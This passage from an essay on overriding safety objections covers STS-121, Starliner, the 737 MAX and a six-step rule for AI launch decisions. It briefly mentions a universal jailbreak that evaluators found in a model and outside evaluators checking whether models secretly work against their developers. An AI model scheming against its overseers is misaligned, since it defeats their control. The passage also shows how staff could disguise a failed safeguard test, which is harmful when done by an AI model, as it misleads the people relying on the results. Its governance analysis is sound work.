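STS-121, the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, publicly tested that arrangement. NASA had removed more than 30 pounds of foam from the fuel tank but left 37 pieces called ice-frost ramps, which weighed about a pound and a half each. Its engineers disagreed about whether to redesign the ramps before flying again. In April 2006 the administrator, Mike Griffin, decided to fly with the ramps unchanged, according to SpaceNews.

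Chief engineer Chris Scolese and head of safety Bryan O'Connor were the only two of about 20 senior officials to vote no-go at the flight readiness review in June, Kestenbaum (2006) reported. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quoted a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres that also called the risk "unacceptable" and thought a catastrophe could easily happen during the life of the programme. According to Spaceflight Now, no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally rated an unacceptable risk.

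Griffin overrode the two officials and explained why before the launch. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he said he did not expect falling foam to kill the crew. He expected them to reach orbit safely, where they could repair the damage or shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. He also openly considered the schedule, which required the shuttle to retire in 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff* quoted him as calling this kind of judgement "what you pay us for as taxpayers". He said he would try to shut the programme down if NASA lost another shuttle.

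Scolese and O'Connor stood by their votes but did not contest the decision. Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that both added handwritten notes to the flight certificate saying they did not oppose the decision, because the crew could wait on the station for rescue. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they said that the agency should redesign the ramps before the flight, but that they believed the crew could return safely.

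Their objection was therefore mainly about losing a shuttle. Griffin treated the crew's safety as a minimum requirement, and beyond that he weighed the schedule against the hardware and the programme's future. The same argument about 2010 would have been much harder to defend if everyone had thought an accident would probably kill the crew.

The rescue plan was weaker than it sounded because a rescue shuttle would have needed its own fuel tank, with similar ramps, and NASA would have had to take the same risk again to save the first crew. The plan also assumed that foam would not destroy the first shuttle on the way up, and that the astronauts would find any serious damage in orbit.

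Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later, which is only weak evidence about who was right. The chance of a safe flight was 99% if the risk of losing the shuttle was one in 100, and still 90% if the risk was one in ten. The landing therefore multiplies the odds of the lower estimate against the higher one by only 1.1.

Regardless of how the flight ended, the decision was better than the one in 1986 because the person with final authority heard the objection from the people making it, answered it publicly under his own name, and had a plan for the crew if he was wrong. The independent authority ensured that he heard the objection, but it couldn't stop the launch. NASA didn't fly a tank built with redesigned ramps until 2008, so a risk that its own experts had rated unacceptable remained through several more flights.

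### Starliner

In June 2024, astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew Boeing's Starliner capsule to the space station on its first test with a crew. Several thrusters failed on the way. The visit was planned to last eight days, but NASA and Boeing extended it for months while they fired the thrusters in orbit and tested others on the ground.

Boeing was confident that its Starliner capsule could bring the astronauts Wilmore and Williams home. NASA's engineers were unsure how the thrusters would behave during the return, and in August the agency decided to send Starliner back empty. The astronauts came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule, according to Aerospace America.

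This time those who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe, and uncertainty about the thrusters was enough to keep the crew off. Caution was also easier for NASA because the astronauts had a safe place to wait and another craft to take them home. Thiokol's engineers had at first suggested something much less disruptive, a delay of a few hours.

Starliner landed safely in September without its crew, who would probably have survived the trip. A safe landing doesn't settle whether NASA was right to bring Starliner back empty or whether Griffin was right to launch Discovery.

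In February 2026, NASA released a 311-page report on its investigation of the Starliner flight. The report classified the flight as a type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, WLRN (2026) reported. Challenger and Columbia are in the same category, but both of Starliner's astronauts came home unhurt. NASA assigns the category partly by the cost of the damage. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) noted that the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware.

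According to Aerospace America, the investigators found that NASA's desire to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden concerns about Starliner's technical problems. This happened before August 2024, when NASA chose the more cautious way to bring the crew home. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, did not put all the blame on Boeing. In a statement reproduced by NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), he pointed out that NASA had accepted the capsule and launched two people in it.

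Wanting two providers is partly a safety reason, because a second craft rescued Starliner's crew. An official who pressed for Starliner's approval could sincerely have believed that it would make astronauts safer. A reviewer need not decide whether that belief was commercial or protective, and need only ask whether it had any bearing on this capsule's fitness to carry people. The general benefit of a second provider does not make a capsule's thrusters more reliable.

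### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

In aviation, pressure on the people who write safety findings can keep an objection from ever reaching anyone who could override it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new airliner design, but it doesn't have enough staff to check every calculation, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees stayed on the company's payroll and reported to its managers.

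Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

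The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. In the survey, 39% of the employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had no reason to exaggerate these figures, but they don't show how many employees changed a finding because of pressure.

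According to the committee, Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. Anything that made MCAS look like an important new system therefore threatened sales. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also knew that a pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a potentially catastrophic delay. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test too, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

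The committee also described a more familiar kind of override, in which FAA specialists wanted Boeing to better protect the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, but FAA managers accepted Boeing's case for not adding protection. The cables had nothing to do with the crashes, so this dispute would have attracted much less attention if MCAS had worked.

After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The estimate worked out to one crash every few years over several decades, which may have made a months-long wait seem tolerable. A second MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

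A law Congress passed in December 2020 lets the FAA fine manufacturers whose managers interfere with these employees, requires the agency to approve their selection, and protects their right to contact the FAA directly. Manufacturers must also disclose more about systems like MCAS. The law still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, since the agency would otherwise have to be far larger.

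An expert panel set up under that law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly over pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs. In 2019 the FAA took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again.

An employee can now contact the regulator directly, which Boisjoly could not easily have done in 1986, but who sets her salary will affect whether she does.

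### Why famous cases give no rate of harm

As in medicine, the best-known overrides are mostly those that ended badly, so Challenger, Columbia and the MAX are poor evidence of how often ignoring safety experts ends in disaster. STS-121, which landed safely, is an exception because two senior officials dissented in public on a flight that reporters were already watching.

Suppose a researcher collects every known override in some industry and finds 13, of which nine ended in disaster and four did no harm. The disaster rate appears to be 69%. Suppose also that nine out of ten disastrous overrides become known, so there were really ten. The true rate then depends on how many harmless ones nobody heard about:

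| Share of harmless overrides that become known | Harmless overrides in total | True disaster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 33% |
| 2% | 200 | 4.8% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 0.5% |

The same 13 cases fit all three rows. More famous disasters would not help the researcher choose between the rows, because the missing information is about the overrides that nobody investigated.

Even the true rate would mean little without the disaster rate for launches to which nobody objected. If that rate is 1%, then in the middle row, launches that went ahead over an objection were nearly five times as likely to end in disaster. In the bottom row, they ended in disaster less often than the rest, which would suggest that the objections were poor warnings or that managers were good at telling which ones to ignore.

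Counting the disasters that were preceded by a warning has a similar flaw. Vaughan found that NASA put more than 700 shuttle parts in the same category of potential catastrophe as the boosters. If engineers had picked half of those parts at random and written memos warning about them, investigators would have found an ignored warning after about half of all failures, and each would have seemed prophetic.

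An investigation can also be selective about whose testimony it makes public. According to Vaughan, 15 working engineers were on the Challenger call, but the commission took public testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. Without testimony from the engineers who favoured it, the public record made the technical disagreement look simpler than it was. Boisjoly said that only the managers in the Utah room had spoken up for launching, but the call also included engineers at two NASA centres.

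Thiokol and NASA compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which hid the pattern that the undamaged flights would have revealed. A researcher who studies only overrides that ended badly makes much the same mistake.

A reliable estimate would require recording every objection before the outcome was known, then tracking both those that managers accepted and those they overruled. The study of drug-approval deadlines came closer to this than any accident report can, because it included the drugs that turned out to be safe. Even then, if managers tend to overrule the weakest objections, overrides will look safer than they would if managers ignored objections regardless of their strength.

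## Writing, applying and checking a rule that holds

If a company recorded every safety objection before launching, researchers could count overrides properly, and the company would find it harder to break its own rule unnoticed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a record for AI developers. The paper looks at fifty older ways of checking decisions, such as referees, second signatures and automatic halts on stock exchanges. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The proposal is an argument rather than an experiment, but it suggests that a company doesn't have to adopt all six steps below at once.

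### 1. Fix the acceptable risk before testing

Before testing starts, the company writes down what result is good enough, how staff will measure it, how many tests they will run and what happens if the model fails. Someone outside the launch team keeps a dated copy.

The standard can be a number or an expert judgement. A number is easy to check, but a model can meet it and still have a flaw that nobody thought to measure, as happened with sycophancy in GPT-4o. Expert testers can notice such a flaw, but a manager can talk them out of their concern. A sensible rule uses the number as a minimum and lets a written concern from the testers delay the launch of a model that meets it.

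The company also has to decide when the standard can change, because tests go out of date. A looser standard should apply only to models that nobody has started testing, while a stricter one can apply at once. A ban on all late changes would have ruled out the limit that Thiokol's engineers proposed before Challenger.

### 2. Keep the people who estimate risk away from the launch

Most judges who had heard a settlement offer could not ignore it, so it is safer if the people who estimate risk never see the sales forecast or the planned release date. They still need to know who will use the model and with what tools, or they will test for the wrong dangers.

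A company can't keep its testers completely uninformed, since they read the news and will hear about a rival's launch. It can more easily separate them from the rewards. It can set their budget for the whole year, keep product managers out of decisions about their promotions, and have them sign and date their estimate before they meet the launch team.

Employees' shares are a harder problem. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. Few of its own staff could meet that standard, which is a good reason to get at least one estimate from outside the company.

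### 3. State who may block

The rule names the person or body that can stop a release, names a deputy, and lists the decisions this power covers. It also specifies whether a launch can go ahead when nobody responds. If it can, an unread email counts as approval. Requiring a signature avoids this, but an absent signatory can then delay a harmless update.

One person is easier to hold responsible than a committee, whose members can blame each other, but is also easier to pressure or replace. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for each decision. They also cite the poll before a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" stops the countdown. Reviews held before the countdown may be less strict, since NASA's administrator overrode two no-go votes before STS-121.

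Published frameworks give little help with making sure someone can independently challenge management. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks, and none scored above 50% on this criterion. OpenAI, NVIDIA and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, did best. Anthropic scored 25% for a policy it has since replaced, and seven companies scored 10% or less. The frameworks did better on setting out how the company decides whether to proceed, with ten of the twelve scoring 50% or more.

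### 4. Put any override in writing

If the rule allows an override, the decider puts it in writing before the launch. The document includes the objection in the objector's own words, the evidence on both sides, the decider's reasons and signature, and the date the permission ends. The board, or whoever else supervises the decider, receives it early enough to intervene. A company that logs the objection only after the launch can show that someone heard it, but not that it could have affected the launch.

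Publishing the whole file would probably deter the most bad decisions, but it could also tell attackers which safeguard is weak and expose a junior employee. If the company keeps the file private, the board can ignore it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an outside supervisor would read everything and the public would get a summary naming the person who made the decision but not the people who challenged it.

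Company lawyers may dislike such a record because a prosecutor can demand it. Staff might then argue the real issues by phone and leave an uninformative file. A rule can discourage this by making a launch without a proper file itself a violation. A good record also protects the person who signed it. Under the proposal, later reviewers ask whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered the warning, so someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly has a defence.

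### 5. Protect the objector's job, budget and access

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had raised concerns internally about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", though talking to the evaluator METR was part of his job. All three say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled.

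OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers fear the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety, Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

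Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and neither can a colleague deciding whether to object. A rule could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the company to give the board's safety committee written reasons before dismissing anyone who has recently objected. If the company suspects a leak, it can suspend the person on full pay until the committee has read the evidence.

A manager can also silence testers without firing them, by giving them less computing power or information. The rule can therefore reserve computing power for testing at the start of the year and list the records that testers may always see.

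Written protections for staff who speak up vary widely. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and G42 at 90%, partly because both provide for anonymous reports. They gave OpenAI 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but did not commit to protecting people from retaliation.

California's SB 53 adds legal protection for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. But the law does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so an employee who takes a concern to an evaluator such as METR may have no protection under it.

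### 6. Set a date for review

Before the release, the company decides who will review the decision and when, and what finding would make it restrict or withdraw the model. Without a deadline, the follow-up may take a decade, as it did for the drug eteplirsen.

Permission to offer the model can either continue until a review ends it or expire unless a review renews it. An expiry date gives the company a strong reason to finish the review on time, but it could cut off customers who depend on the model. The company could instead let existing customers keep access and stop adding new ones.

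Launches that went well need a review too, because a bad decision can have a lucky result. If a company punishes people only for bad outcomes, it teaches them to avoid difficult decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

### A veto or a recorded override

People will probably write down objections more often and earlier than they would use a veto, because writing an objection is easier. Although a veto looks stronger because nobody may launch over it, its holder may hesitate to use it, since stopping a launch worth billions takes confidence and upsets colleagues.

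Suppose a reviewer has doubts about ten launches. If she had a veto, she would dare to stop only three. If she could only object on the record, she would object to eight. If the decision-maker then stopped half of those eight, four launches would be stopped, more than with the veto. If the decision-maker stopped only a quarter, two would be, fewer than with the veto. Nobody has published these rates for an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to report how many decisions staff challenged and how many changed as a result. They consider the number that changed more informative than the number of stops.

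OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its chair says it has more often delayed releases by asking for information. This suggests that people with a veto rely mostly on milder methods.

Managers are more likely to evade a veto than a requirement to record overrides, because the decider can meet that requirement simply by signing. To evade a veto, they can declare a launch exempt, call it an experiment, or help choose a veto holder who rarely refuses. Signing overrides can become routine, however, as it did with NASA's waivers for the shuttle boosters. A rule can limit this by sending a second override of the same objection to the board.

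The best arrangement probably combines a veto for some decisions with the chief executive's judgment for others. Someone with a veto should have to consent before the company publishes a model's weights, which is irreversible, or generally releases a model that has failed its minimum standard. The chief executive can decide, and sign for, a question such as whether fifty vetted customers should wait another week.

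The company should also rehearse the veto, since a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, "a claim, not a fact". For example, the veto holder could stop a minor release while an outsider watches.

### What outsiders can check

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz describes the terms on his blog, thezvi:

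| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access to approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
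| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They are therefore unlikely to review an override. A longer study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer, because OpenAI intends to share how test results affect its release decisions.

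The limits on conversation matter most for someone whose objection a manager has ignored. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Evaluators also cannot read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

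UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold data for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the data are unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm something, which is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

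Anthropic has given METR more access. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, has less access and needs approval to publish.

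This goes further than any of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, since all of them got 0% on a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. But the redactions can be extensive, as METR has already found. Clubic reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside banks and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their regulators, and METR can criticise a launch but has no power to stop it.

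Evaluators also need time to test the version that customers will use. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A rule can prevent this by reserving a week for outside tests after the last change to the safeguards.

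The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, calls for some of the same institutions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its new assessments support this commitment. But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it names no common auditor or testing method. A company could have all four layers and still launch a model before fixing a problem that those checks revealed.

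An audit required by law, as in Illinois, is harder to cancel when a launch is close, but its value depends on what the auditor is allowed to judge. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the roughly annual outside reviews covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether an executive had signed an override and sent it to the board, but not whether the executive's reasons were good.

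Attorneys general can demand the file and sue, but usually after the damage is done. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents OpenAI has reported, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. A court could count many more violations, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

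The state also argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court could therefore weigh harms and benefits that the company's rule excluded.

Reading a technical file takes expertise too. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

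### A failed test two weeks before launch

In March, a hypothetical company writes a rule that a safeguard must block at least 99% of attacks before general release. The rule specifies a test with 1,000 attacks, so no more than ten may succeed. In September, two weeks before the launch, 30 succeed. The next morning, a rival announces a similar model.

A safeguard that blocks 97% of attacks lets through three times as many as one that blocks 99%. If people made 10,000 serious attempts in the first month, about 300 would succeed instead of 100. Bad luck doesn't plausibly explain the 97% score, because a safeguard that really blocked 99% would score that low less than once in a million tests.

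The company has four honest options, and each leaves its own trace:

- It can repair the safeguard and test it on 1,000 new attacks of the same kind, which the engineers haven't seen. The file then contains two dated results.
- It can postpone the launch. The file shows the old date, the new date and the reason.
- It can release the model to a few vetted customers, if the rule already has a standard for this and the model meets it. The file lists the customers and their safeguards.
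- It can override the minimum, if the rule allows that. The file contains the objection, the reasons and a signature from before the launch.

Suppose the engineers repair the safeguard and 15 attacks succeed in the second test. The safeguard has failed, because the company set the limit at ten in March. Someone will propose passing it anyway, since a safeguard that really blocked 99% of attacks would do this badly about 8% of the time. The company should have aimed to block more than 99%, because a safeguard that blocks exactly 99% passes this test only 58% of the time, while one that blocks 99.5% passes about 99% of the time.

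If the rule allows an override, the chief executive might give three reasons for using it: a rival is about to launch, staff monitor the model's use, and the company can withdraw the model within an hour. A reviewer strikes out the first reason and asks for evidence for the other two. If monitoring would stop five of the 15 attacks before they did harm, ten would remain, which is the number the rule allows. That may be a good reason to go ahead, but under the rule only attacks that the safeguard blocks count as stopped, so the file should record an override and not a pass.

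The company could also disguise the original failure. If staff delete 21 of the 30 successful attacks as unrealistic, the safeguard has blocked 970 of the remaining 979, or 99.1%. Even if those 21 were unrealistic, the same proportion of the blocked attacks might be too, and deleting all the unrealistic attacks would leave 291 blocked and nine successful, which is 97% again. Staff could also reach 99.1% by counting an attack as successful only when the model gives complete instructions, if just nine of the 30 meet that definition.

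| Disguise | What would make it honest | Trace in the file |
|---|---|---|
| A new test set | Someone who hasn't seen the results applies the same criteria to every attack | A second set that staff created after the first result |
| A narrower definition | The company applies it only to later models | An edit dated between the test and the launch |
| A "preview" label | Few people have access, and the company meets a standard it set for previews in advance | Open sign-up, with prices and user numbers like those of a full launch |

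Small test sets make it easier to pass by luck. If each set had 100 attacks and the rule allowed one to succeed, a safeguard that blocked 97% of attacks on average would pass 19% of the time. A team that tried five new sets would have a 66% chance of passing at least one. The rule should therefore require staff to keep the log of every run, including failures.

Changes to a definition can be hard to find even when the company keeps a record. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without all the details it had promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic said that a revision in October 2024, months before the launch, had changed how the levels worked. But the main version history did not mention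 that Anthropic had dropped the promise, and readers had to open a linked document with marked changes to find this out.

### Questions for an outside reviewer

- When did the company set the standard, and had anyone seen test results by then?
- Who estimated the risk, and what did they stand to gain from the launch?
- How many times did staff run the test, and where are the failed runs?
- Did outsiders test the same version that customers received?
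- Who could have stopped the launch, and when did they last use or rehearse that power?
- Who objected, and did the decider answer in writing before the launch?
- Do the reasons still support the launch without revenue, rivals and the planned date?
- Do the people who objected still have their jobs, budgets and access?
- When is the next review, and what finding would make the company withdraw the model?
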